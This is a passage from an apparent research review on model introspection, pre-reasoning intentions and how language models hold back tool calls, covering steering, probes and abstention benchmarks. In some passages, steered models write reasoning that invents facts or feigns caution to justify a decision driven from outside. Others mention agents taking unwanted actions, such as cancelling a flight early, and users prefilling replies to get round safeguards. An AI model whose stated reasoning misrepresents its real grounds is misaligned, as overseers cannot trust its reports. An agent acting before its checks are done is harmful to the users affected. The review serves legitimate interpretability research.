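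One constant vector cannot contain a separate detector for every concept, so Gemma must already have had most of what it needed to detect injections. Suppose it reports an injection when the evidence exceeds 3, and a typical injection provides evidence of 2 while an ordinary run provides none. Lowering the threshold to 1 would reveal the injections without causing false alarms. The researchers also found that the vector suppresses the most important gate and makes Gemma more assertive in its reports, which supports this explanation. The training works for many concepts, but it seems to bring out an existing detector rather than teach a new ability.

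Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained DeepSeek-7B to report concepts injected into it. Before training, the model correctly named the concept in only 1 of 240 injections. The training used 40 concepts, each injected only at the last token of the prompt, so the model had to keep the information while it wrote its reply. On 20 new concepts, the trained model correctly named 85% at the lowest injection strength and 55% at the highest. It detected 95% at every strength, but strong injections often made it repeat itself.

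The trained model raised no false alarms in 60 runs without an injection, but those runs contained nothing about any concept, so they were close to repetitions of the same few prompts. The vectors for the new concepts were made with the same recipe as the training vectors and injected at the same layer and position. The model had learned to translate this kind of vector into words, including vectors it had never seen, but the test does not show that it could report any other kind of internal state. Fonseca Rivera does not claim that the model has a metacognitive representation.

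Models seem to detect a wider range of disturbances when they are trained on a wider range. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained small Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy, averaged over many layers and injection strengths, rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. It reached only 28.2% when every training injection was at the same layer, and 14.9% when the training injections were random noise instead of concepts.

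To test whether the skill transferred, Hahami and colleagues asked the models which of two sentences had the stronger injection, a task absent from the training. The small model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to as much as 52.2%, which they describe as generalisation, though guessing gives 50% and the larger models' averages stayed below that. At the best combination of layer and strength, the small model improved from 49.9% to 100%, so the skill transferred to some extent, but only under some conditions.

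### Reports that bypass the internal state

Training can also produce accurate reports for the wrong reason. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett use the term "causal bypassing" for cases where an intervention changes both a state and the report of it, but does not change the report through the state. According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett consider the detection of injected thoughts the best existing test for ruling this out, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection. Training on injections weakens that argument because it can create a direct connection from vectors of a certain kind to the words "I detect an injected thought".

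A related problem is that a model can report one internal signal accurately by relying on another that usually occurs with it. Suppose researchers train the travel program to report whether it has registered a missing seat check. In ordinary runs, the program could answer correctly by using another signal, such as how many tool results it has received. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues, who found that accurate reports of internal signals can depend on correlated information in this way, and that training on interventions reduces the dependence. For the travel program, such training would change only the signal for the missing check and reward only reports that matched the change.

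Training a model to report a state may also change that state, just as training a network to predict its own activations can change those activations. In a comparable case, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space. Removing these representations largely reversed the improvement. A travel program trained to say that it should check for a seat might likewise start checking for one.

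## Is an intended action encoded before the model reasons about it?

The travel program can veto a cancellation only if it has prepared one before it writes the tool call. Many models write out their reasoning before the call, so the program might settle on cancelling before it reasons, while it reasons, or only as it begins the call. In the last case, it has no earlier intention to veto.

Here, an intention is an internal state that predicts a later action, changes the action when researchers alter the state, and persists while the model writes other text. A state that only predicts the action may reflect something in the prompt, and one that causes the action without persisting may be just the last step of the computation, which every action has. Researchers can test for persistence by changing the state at an early position, leaving the text alone, and checking whether the later action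 changes. The state need not be conscious, and the model need not be able to report it.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

In an early example from 2025, Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic found that when Claude wrote poetry, it chose the rhyme at the end of a line before writing the words that led up to it. For instance, if the first line ends in "night", a model might represent "light" before it begins the second. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a test on open models, notes that the original study found planned words in only about half of its poems.

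In open models, a state that predicts the rhyme often does not cause it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models of many sizes from three families. The coming rhyme could be decoded with probes at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But activation patching at the line break affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. In the other models, the rhyme still depended directly on the earlier word it had to match.

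Steering experiments give more support for planning, partly because of where researchers apply the steering. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the last word of the first line reliably changed the rhyme in every model tested, while steering at the line break worked in only some, including Claude Haiku and Gemma 3 27B. The model has to rhyme with the last word of the first line, so steering there may only change the sound it later looks back at. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that in larger models, steering at the end of the first line also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, which is better evidence of planning. The smaller models in *Planning or Improvisation?* apparently chose the rhyme only when they wrote it.

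### Tool calls that a probe can predict

For an agent, the more important choice is whether to act at all. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of two open reasoning models just before they wrote their first word of reasoning. A linear probe on these activations predicted whether each model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs. The decision became harder to decode about 5% of the way into the reasoning, but was almost perfectly decodable by the end. The probe's early prediction matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

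The researchers also used these early activations to build a steering vector for tool calls. They tested it on 100 examples in each direction, all of which the model would normally have decided the other way. Their abstract gives the range of flipped decisions as 7% to 79%. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, the rates were:

| | Benchmark | Steered away from a tool call | Steered towards a tool call |
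|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

The written reasoning often justified the flip. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen reasoned that it could not play music and said so. When steered towards a tool call, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, and did so. Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed, and their labels matched for 58 of Qwen's flips towards a tool call on When2Call. In 53 of these, the reasoning included made-up facts, default values or user wishes. In the other five, it acknowledged a constraint and then dismissed it.

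Steering could also produce apparent caution. When a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen normally searched immediately. When it was steered away from making the search, it wrote nearly three times as much, suggested that the search might need a state as well as a city, and asked for more details. Anyone who read only this reasoning would think the missing state had stopped the search, rather than the steering.

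These results show that the direction influences the decision, but they do not isolate the effect of the model's state before reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the vector from early activations but added it throughout the prompt and the reply, so it could also have affected the reasoning as the model wrote it. This may be why Qwen was easier to steer with reasoning on than off.

The prompt might also explain much of the probe's success. Some test cases offered no suitable tool, or no tools at all, and the researchers did not report how well a classifier could predict the decision from the text alone. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) likewise uses a probe on the prompt to predict whether a task needs a tool. But a model can encode that a task needs a tool without intending to call one.

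### Commitment halfway through the reasoning

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tracked how an agent's decisions formed. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a small grid. It wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers cut this reasoning off at many points and made the model choose a direction immediately.

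Let aₖ be the move it prefers at the k-th of K such checks. Commitment is the smallest k for which

aₖ = aₖ₊₁ = … = a_K

If the preferences at six checks are up, left, up, right, right and right, the agent commits at the fourth check, when its preference settles after three switches. Across 1,276 decisions, the agent switched 6.0 times on average before committing, and the median commitment came about halfway (0.49) through the reasoning. The agent's eventual move had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four directions. That average had reached 0.92 by the final quarter.

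The agent usually settled on a move well before it said so. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify a written commitment, the agent's preference almost always stabilised before that commitment, by a median of 523 tokens. The preference also strengthened in much the same way when they looked only at text from before the agent first proposed a move.

An agent that has committed to a move in this sense can still change it. When Okcu and colleagues added one sentence claiming that the second most likely move was correct, the agent always switched to that move if the probability of its eventual move was still below 0.7. Even when that probability was 0.95 or above, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

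Changing activations had much less effect. Steering the last 12 tokens of the reasoning towards a chosen move succeeded 3.6% of the time, the same rate as steering with a random vector. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. This may be because the model could still retrieve the earlier reasoning, which these edits left intact. If so, the text itself may help maintain an intention.

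The agent seldom switched preference because it had corrected a mistake about the grid. The researchers asked it about its surroundings at different points, and an answer changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, in only 14 of 682 switches. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway.

### A decision that appears at the end

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a choice between acting and holding back. An assistant based on Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and had to decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. One version reasoned first. The researchers had trained another to give its decision immediately. They compared probes on the activations with a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation:

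| | Probe before any output | Text alone | Probe after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to decide immediately | 0.997 | 0.621 | no reasoning |
| Reasons first | 0.664 | 0.631 | 0.976 |

The figures are AUROC scores. For the reasoning version, the early probe barely beat the text classifier. Probes applied a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning did no better, scoring between 0.64 and 0.68, so the decision became readable only in the last quarter. The high score at the end warrants some caution, because by then a probe may be detecting a conclusion that the model has just written down.

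The score of 0.997 is also less striking than it looks, because the next token this version produced was the decision itself. The probe predicted the action from the state just before it, but the test could not show whether that state would have persisted through other text.

In this task, Qwen needed to reason to hold back. Without reasoning or special training, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, this fell to 23.2%, but Qwen also missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. Some of the improvement came from just being in reasoning mode. The content of the reasoning also had a modest effect, since decisions stayed closer to the original ones when Mendi and Bent kept the first half of the reasoning than when they replaced it with filler.

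### Why the results differ

The tasks probably explain part of the difference. While reading the prompt, a model can often tell whether a suitable tool exists. Planning a route past walls and a locked door takes more steps, and a model may be unable to complete them before it starts writing. Judging whether a conversation needs someone else to speak may also take some reasoning.

Training can move the decision earlier. The version of Qwen trained to decide immediately had to compute its choice by the end of the prompt, while the reasoning version could compute it later.

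The choice of baseline may matter most. If a classifier that reads only the prompt predicts tool calls with an AUROC of 0.93, a probe that scores 0.95 adds little. Mendi and Bent made this comparison for conversations. They found a modest early signal beyond the text when they used complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, so their result depends on the type of conversation tested.

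The methods also measure different things. A probe can detect any trace that predicts the final action, while cutting off the reasoning shows what the model would do if it had to act at once. An early tendency could predict the final choice fairly well even if the model changed its preference several times in between. The dip in the probe's performance early in the reasoning about tool calls would be consistent with this. A clearer test would use one model on all three tasks, compare each probe with a text classifier, and steer only at the last position before the reasoning begins.

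*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) offers a possible example of a tendency that falls short of an intention. Jo told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there. The car has to be at the car wash, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. Jo then used another language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read which option Qwen was leaning towards just before it recommended one. The reading was "walk" in 10 of 16 replies that then recommended walking, and in 5 of 6 that then recommended driving.

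Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning sometimes overrides it. If so, the reading picked up the default without predicting the action. The samples are small, and the method depends heavily on the wording of the question. When Jo tested it on text that already contained a recommendation to walk, an open question got the right answer in 2 of 16 cases, and a question that named both options got it in 11.

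### Does a model consult its intentions?

An agent could have an intention without ever checking its behaviour against it. To test whether Claude makes such a check, Lindsey gave it a sentence, such as one about a painting that hung crookedly, and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey wrote Claude's reply for it, using a random word such as "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude usually called it an accident.

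Lindsey then repeated the test, injecting the concept "bread" while Claude read the sentence, before the word appeared. Claude more often accepted the word as intended, and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Injecting a concept that didn't match the word did not have a similar effect, nor did injecting "bread" afterwards, while Claude read the question about its intention.

The text was the same with and without the injection, so Claude's judgment of the word would not have changed if Claude had only worked out afresh from the text what it would have said. It must have used activations from before the word. But those activations may not have represented an intention. The injection could have made the sentence itself seem related to bread, and "bread" would then be a natural word to think of, whether or not Claude had planned to say it. Lindsey accepts that there is a range of possibilities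 between rereading the raw text and retrieving a stored intention.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used intentions closer to those a model forms by itself. When they asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, it chose the same few foods far more consistently than the version without post-training. They then began some of its answers with "Haggis is" and afterwards asked it whether someone else had written the beginning. Across five such topics, it gave the correct answer, "prefilled", a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

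To find out what this verdict depended on, they replaced the keys and values stored for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. Attention uses these keys and values to retrieve information from earlier text. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. In the opposite test, where the model had chosen its topic freely, a similar replacement could make it disown its answer for all eight topics tried.

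The replacement may have changed more than the intention. Keys and values from "Describe haggis" also carry the content of that request, so the model might only have checked whether its answer fitted the question. Such a check cannot explain why it noticed the inserted beginning in the first place, since haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". To notice the insertion, the model needed some information about what it would have chosen, either stored or worked out again.

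Lindsey proposes a simple mechanism for the single-word test, in which an attention head compares the word in the reply with the word that earlier activations had predicted. If q represents the word that appeared and k the word that Claude was set to say, a large product q · k means they match. This comparison would be enough to produce "I meant to say that" or "it was an accident", and it would help a model notice when a user had written part of its reply to get around its safeguards.

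Whether such a comparison counts as self-monitoring depends on how strictly one defines the term. Like the robot that compares its actions with its recorded intentions, the model uses information about its own earlier state to detect a mismatch between that state and its output. But the model need not represent the earlier state *as* an intention. Singh and colleagues point out that a model also uses its internal states to judge the sentiment of a text, and nobody calls that introspection. The experiments fit the simpler reading that models only check whether an output is consistent with what came before.

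The timing of this check limits what it could control. G. and Lindsey could reverse the verdict even by replacing the keys and values after the model had finished its answer, which suggests that the model makes the comparison only when it is about to give a verdict. The model also becomes less certain of its next words after an unplanned beginning, without being asked about it, but this reaction seems to use a different mechanism. If a travel program compared its actions with its intentions only when asked, it could report that it had not meant to cancel a flight, but it could not use that comparison to prevent the cancellation.

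## How does a language model hold back a tool call or a thought?

A probe can sometimes predict a tool call before a model starts to reason, but this does not explain how a model decides against a call. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, traced that decision in Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. In this mode, the first token of the reply shows the decision, because it is either a marker that opens a tool call or the beginning of an ordinary answer.

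### One verb switches the call on or off

The researchers gave Qwen a programming task and a tool for writing files. Qwen called the tool when the request began with "write" but answered in text when an otherwise identical request began with "discuss". The researchers collected 500 such pairs of requests, each with one execution verb ("write", "save", "build") and one analysis verb ("discuss", "explore", "review"), and kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision.

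Activation patching located the point where the verb takes effect. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position of the prompt from the execution request into the analysis request. At layer 24 of 36, this restored the call in every test pair. They then averaged the difference at that layer over 300 pairs:

μ = (1/300) Σᵢ [h₂₄(execution requestᵢ) − h₂₄(analysis requestᵢ)]

They call μ the tool-call vector. On the other 200 pairs, it had a complete effect in both directions:

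| Intervention at layer 24 | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding μ to analysis requests | 0% | 100% |
| Subtracting μ from execution requests | 100% | 0% |

The starting rates are this clean because of how the researchers selected the pairs. Random vectors of the same size had much less effect, though in a separate sample, adding one at layer 24 still produced tool calls on 18.7% of analysis requests.

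The vector also worked outside programming. After the researchers adjusted its length, it switched calls on and off in every test with web searches, database queries and emails. Subtracting the original vector stopped 93.1% of calls when the request only implied that something needed doing, as in "I haven't gotten to ... yet".

### A standing tendency to call

Gong and colleagues found that analysis verbs such as "discuss" suppress a tool call more than verbs such as "write" trigger one. With neutral verbs such as "handle" or "consider", Qwen gave the call an average probability of 0.85, so it tended to call the tool even without a clear instruction to act. Analysis verbs lowered the probability to 0.004.

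To find the source of this tendency, they removed parts of the standard text that surrounds a request. This text contains role instructions, a description of the tool, and a template for formatting a call.

| Text around the request | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| No tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| No format template | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

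The format template makes Qwen tend to start a tool call, and the tool description makes that tendency depend on the request. With the template alone, Qwen almost always started a call even though the prompt described no tool, so the tendency does not reflect a judgement that a tool would help. The prompt still had to contain a task, since greetings and unrelated questions produced no calls.

Most of the difference between analysis requests and execution requests forms in the MLPs of layers 20 to 23. The researchers split the output of these MLPs into features with transcoders, as Macar and colleagues did for Gemma's reports of injected concepts. Features more active on analysis requests contributed about twice as much to the difference as those more active on execution requests. Many of the analysis features reduce the activation along the tool-call vector. One is associated with words such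 as "none", "neither" and "nothing", and responds most strongly to requests to discuss or explore.

Silencing the five strongest suppressing features raised the rate of tool calls on analysis requests from 3.0% to 25.5%, while silencing five random suppressing features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. The five had this effect even though these layers contain 655,360 features. But three quarters of the requests still produced no call, so most of the suppression must come from other features.

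In another experiment, the researchers exchanged the MLP outputs of all four layers between the two kinds of request. Putting their results on one scale shows how little it takes to bring calls back. The scale measures how far the state at layer 24 has moved along the tool-call vector, from 0 for analysis requests to 60 for execution requests:

| Request and intervention | Position | Calls |
|---|---|---|
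| Analysis, unchanged | 0 | 3% |
| Analysis, five suppressing features silenced | 5 | 25.5% |
| Execution, with MLP outputs from analysis | 16 | 93% |
| Analysis, with MLP outputs from execution | 45 | 95% |
| Execution, unchanged | 60 | 100% |

A state only about a quarter of the way along the scale usually produces a call, so a request has to push Qwen almost to the analysis end to prevent one. Other parts of the state also matter, since calls fell to 58% when the researchers left the third row's position at 16 but restored everything else to its original value.

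Later layers turn this state into the first token of the reply. Three attention heads in layers 29 and 33 attend more to the format template on execution requests than on analysis requests, and add more to the score of the marker that opens a call. Adding the tool-call vector to an analysis request raises their contribution to that score almost to its level on execution requests, although the text has not changed.

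### Other models and longer sessions

Gong and colleagues found a tool-call vector in seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families. Patching at the best layer restored calls on 93.5% to 100% of analysis requests. In every model, features more active on analysis requests contributed 1.3 to 3.3 times as much as features more active on execution requests. The vector carried over least well in Granite, where subtracting it stopped only 35.5% of calls that followed implied requests.

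The vector was also less reliable in long customer service sessions. For Qwen3-8B, these sessions ran from 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of Qwen's calls, compared with 61% to 97% for the other six models. At Qwen's rate, an operator using the vector to keep a travel program from cancelling flights would let most cancellations through. Adding the vector produced calls at 70% of the points where Qwen would have replied in text.

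Not all models have a strong tendency to call tools. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) gave five models a prompt that allowed tools but did not require them, and the models' call rates ranged from 7% to 83%. A steering vector extracted separately for each model could lower all five rates to zero and raise four to 100%.

The model with the lowest rate, a version of Qwen3-4B, made too few calls. Without steering, it answered 29% of questions about obscure subjects correctly, yet almost never searched the web for them. Steering towards calls raised its accuracy to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question. In a test that mixed obscure and well-known subjects, the additional searches were mostly for the obscure ones. The model's activations therefore contained information that distinguished questions it needed to look up from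 those it did not, but this information had hardly affected its decisions without steering. It may have reflected only a cue in the question, such as an unfamiliar name, rather than the model's own uncertainty.

### When declining is the default

The Anthropic researchers who found Claude choosing rhymes in advance also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude did not recognise the name and replied that it could not say. This reply was caused by a group of "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default whenever a person addresses Claude as an assistant.

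When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a familiar name and a known answer suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude says "basketball". Activating the known-answer features when the question was about Batkin made Claude name a seemingly random sport. Weakening them when it was about Jordan sometimes made Claude express uncertainty. These effects required strong interventions, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

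Suppression therefore leads to restraint in Qwen, where it stops a tool call that would otherwise be likely, and to action in Claude, where it stops a refusal to answer. Claude's arrangement resembles the basal ganglia in Wiecki and Frank's model, where a movement happens only if something lifts a constant suppression. Gong and colleagues compare Qwen's arrangement with how models refuse harmful requests, where a compact internal signal also overrides a strong tendency.

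Qwen makes an unwanted call if its suppressing features do not respond. Claude can fail to decline a question when it recognises a name but does not know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known one that he had not written. Its features for known names were weakly active, and it declined to answer when the researchers strongly inhibited them. Recognising a name is a poor way to check whether one knows the answer, so this mechanism is at best a simple form of metacognition.

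### A veto or a choice between options?

The work on Qwen shows the model suppressing a standing tendency to call a tool. It does not show that the model had already prepared a call or that it started the inhibition itself, as a veto would require. The word "discuss" comes from the user and is in the prompt from the start, like the signal not to press in a go/no-go task.

The evidence that Qwen tends to call tools comes mostly from comparing different prompts. If Qwen prepared a call and then cancelled it, its state might move towards the call in earlier layers and then back within a single analysis run, much as a finger muscle can start to contract and then stop. Gong and colleagues mainly measured the difference between the two kinds of request, which stays near zero for the first fifteen layers and grows most in layers 20 to 23. This shows where the two runs separate, but not whether the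 state in either run moves towards a call and then back.

How much of the effect counts as suppression also depends on the baseline. Given a task with no verb, Qwen called the tool 32.3% of the time. Compared with that, neutral and execution verbs promoted the call, raising the rate to 86.7% and 100%, while analysis verbs lowered it to zero. The silencing experiment is better evidence of suppression because it changes the model and keeps the request the same.

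Ordinary selection between options can explain the results. A model that gives the highest score to one option has to give lower scores to the others, and some of its components will do this by subtracting from them. Changing the tool changes which verbs prevent a call:

| | Tool for writing files | Tool for submitting reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Write" | 100% | 34% |
| "Review" | 4% | 100% |

How often Qwen calls the available tool depends on whether that tool does what the request asks for, so Qwen is not simply treating "review" as a signal to stop.

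The choice of tool also looks like a competition. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) subtracts the average activations for one tool from those for another and uses the difference to steer the model. Across eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of the pairs tested. Models called the wrong tool more often when a request was about equally close to two tools, as one would expect if the tools compete.

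These experiments don't show that a model represents the call as its own upcoming action. The feature associated with "none" and "nothing" could simply mean that the model registers that the request doesn't need the tool. The state at layer 24 also doesn't meet the definition of intention used for Claude's planned rhymes and the agents on the grid, because no text comes between it and the call, so the experiments could not test whether the state would persist. It would be better to look for a veto in a model that reasons before it acts.

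Selection can restrain an agent well if it depends on the right conditions. But a traveller who writes "cancel my flight and rebook me" uses two execution verbs, so the wording gives the program no reason to wait. To prevent an early cancellation, the features that suppress the tool call would have to respond to the fact that the program has not yet checked for a replacement seat.

### Calling, asking or declining

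An agent that holds back a tool call still has to respond. If a user says "Adjust the sound level" without giving a volume, the agent should ask for one, or say so if it has no tool for changing the volume. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can make a model call a tool, ask for clarification or abstain as the situation requires. They built a separate vector for each action from pairs of replies to the same request, and compared steering with simply instructing the model to behave as intended.

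In the single-turn test, a clarifying or abstaining model then received the missing information or tool, and had to make the call. The multi-turn test used whole conversations in which earlier tool calls affected later ones. The table gives success rates, with the best result from any steering method:

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First decision** | | | |
| No intervention | 32.0% | 25.7% | 38.7% |
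| Instruction | 40.5% | 41.0% | 65.7% |
| Steering | 42.0% | 29.2% | 46.3% |
| **First decision and later call** | | | |
| No intervention | 13.0% | 2.0% | 20.5% |
| Instruction | 24.5% | 20.8% | 45.3% |
| Steering | 18.3% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| **Whole conversation** | | | |
| No intervention | 8.3% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Instruction | 9.5% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Steering | 10.5% | 7.0% | 1.2% |

Steering usually helped a little, but an instruction helped more in five of the six single-turn comparisons. Steering did slightly better in whole conversations, where every method failed at least 89% of the time. The models tested are small and older, so their low scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do without help.

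The near-perfect control over Qwen's first token is consistent with these results, because Cai and colleagues required much more. Qwen had to hold back the tool call, ask the right question and stop holding back at the right time. When a user asked for a stock price without naming the company, the unsteered Qwen filled in Apple's symbol itself and called the tool. When steered towards clarifying, it asked which stock the user meant, then called the tool with the symbol the user supplied.

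Many follow-ups may have failed because the researchers kept the same steering active after the missing information arrived, so a vector that encouraged asking could also interfere with the call. A person who waits for an answer before acting has to notice when it arrives, but a fixed vector steers the model the same way before and after. The models also did not choose which vector to apply, so even a high score would have shown that an outsider could control them, not that they could control themselves.

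### Trying not to think about aquariums

Metzinger's concept of veto autonomy covers thoughts as well as actions. In a language model, the nearest equivalents of a thought are a concept represented in its activations and a step of written reasoning. Researchers have tested whether models can hold back either one.

Lindsey told Claude to write out a given sentence and, while doing so, either to think about an unrelated subject, such as aquariums, or not to think about it. The sentence was the same in both cases. At each token of the sentence, Lindsey compared the activations h with a vector v for the concept:

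similarity = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

Dividing by the lengths of both vectors makes the similarity depend only on their directions. Vectors for unrelated words provided a baseline. In all the models tested, the similarity was above the baseline when the model was told to think about the subject, and higher than when it was told not to. In most models, it stayed somewhat above the baseline even when the model was told not to think about the subject.

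Offering the models a reward for thinking about the subject had much the same effect as directly instructing them to do so. Mentioning the subject in a positive or negative sentence, such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", made little or no difference. The models therefore responded to what they were asked to do, and not only to a "don't" near the word.

It is less clear that the models inhibited anything. The difference could arise because the first instruction strengthens the concept, even if the second doesn't weaken it. The remaining trace is also unsurprising, since an instruction not to think about aquariums has to mention them. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not need introspection and probably uses many of the same mechanisms as talking about the subject.

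In the Claude 3 models, the concept remained above the baseline in the final layer, where it could still affect the choice of words. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, it had faded to the baseline by that layer. Opus 4.1 could represent aquariums while it wrote about something else, with effectively no influence on the text. This is better evidence that a model can keep a thought out of its output than that it can stop having the thought.

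### Reasoning when told not to

Written reasoning is easier to observe. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions from standard benchmarks and examined the text around each final answer. Another language model, GPT-5.5, judged whether that text contained at least one step of inference. One line of arithmetic was enough to count as reasoning, but a short lead-in such as "The answer is" was not. GPT-5.5's judgements agreed with those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average.

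The researchers compared two settings. In the first, they switched off the model's thinking mode, or minimized it where they could not switch it off. In the second, they also told the model to answer without reasoning.

| Type of question | Replies with reasoning, thinking mode off | Replies with reasoning, also told not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
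| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The second setting tests restraint better, because switching off the thinking mode does not tell a model to leave out its reasoning. Even when explicitly told to leave it out, models included reasoning in most of their replies to open-ended questions. Lei and colleagues call this "thinking inertia".

The open-ended questions were mostly mathematical, so they may have required more work. To separate the effect of answer format from that of difficulty, the researchers rewrote a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions and gave them to Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off. Reasoning appeared in 87% of replies to the original versions, 37% when the question proposed an answer and asked whether it was right, and 90% when the model had to produce the answer itself. The answer format therefore affects how often the model reasons, even when the problem is the same.

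In the five models whose thinking mode could be fully switched off, the instruction not to reason lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on open-ended questions but hardly changed it on yes-or-no questions. The reasoning was therefore useful on open-ended questions, and a model that continues to calculate despite the instruction may be giving priority to a correct answer. It may also be unable to stop, as the term "inertia" suggests.

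Lei and colleagues also tried to block the reasoning by writing the start of the reply themselves, up to the point where the answer should appear. In the four models they tested this way, accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. In some replies, the models reasoned inside the space meant for the answer, and in others they gave an answer, worked through the problem, and gave another.

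For these questions, the models work out the answer partly by writing, so holding back the text also holds back some of the computation. For easier questions, a model may infer the answer in its activations and leave the reasoning out of its reply. Lei and colleagues measured only visible text, so a bare "yes" could come from a model that did not reason or from one that kept its reasoning out of the text, as Opus kept aquariums out of its sentence.

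## Do AI agents stop when they should?

### Laboratory tasks without a clock

Psychologists often study restraint with tasks in which the wrong response comes easily. In the Stroop task, a person sees the word "red" in green ink and has to name the colour of the ink, although reading the word is the stronger habit. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turned this task, the go/no-go task and eleven others into text and gave them to 54 open models. In the Stroop task, a written colour label replaced the ink. In the go/no-go task, models answered "press" or "withhold" instead of pressing a button. Its human results come from earlier studies of the original tasks.

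| | People | All 54 models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong presses on no-go trials | 21.4% | 25.4% |
| Stroop accuracy when word and colour match | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop accuracy when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |

On conflicting Stroop trials, the models answered with the word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. These averages cover models from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters, and the larger ones did much better. None of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters made a wrong press. Conflict lowered their Stroop accuracy by about four percentage points more than it lowered people's, a difference that could be due to chance.

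The perfect go/no-go score does not show that large models are better than people at stopping. People have to respond quickly, so a press can be under way before they have fully taken in the signal. A model reads the whole prompt before it starts to answer, and it has no deadline. In race-model terms, the go process gets no head start over the stop process. The text version tests whether a model can apply a rule before it acts, which a person with unlimited time would also find easy.

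Untimed tests of models also provide no reaction times, which in people show the effort of inhibition even when the answer is right. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the comparison with people fair by preventing six older open models from reasoning before they answered. In their flanker task, the model had to respond to the centre letter of a string and ignore the letters around it. When the surrounding letters called for a different response, the models' accuracy was about 40% to 60%, compared with 93% to 96% for people. Even when the models were right on these trials, they gave the correct answer a lower probability, which may be the nearest thing to a slower response. But de Langis and colleagues point out that the models may have had trouble finding the centre letter. Preventing reasoning also doesn't recreate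 time pressure, because a model passes every token through the same number of layers whether the trial is easy or hard.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

Agents that use tools can do damage if they fail to stop, and can be useless if they stop too often. AGENTABSTAIN, which is also the source of the example about the travel program's cancelled flight, measures both failures with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, and the other task differs by a single change to the request, the tools or the simulated environment that gives the agent a reason not to act. For example, an agent has to confirm that a draft law is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing about it. In the version where it should hold back, the year is 2024 in the file's own data but 2025 in the official registry.

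An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right. One that always acts fails every pair, as does one that always refuses. If an agent ignores the details and acts with probability p, its chance of passing is

p(1 − p) ≤ 1/4

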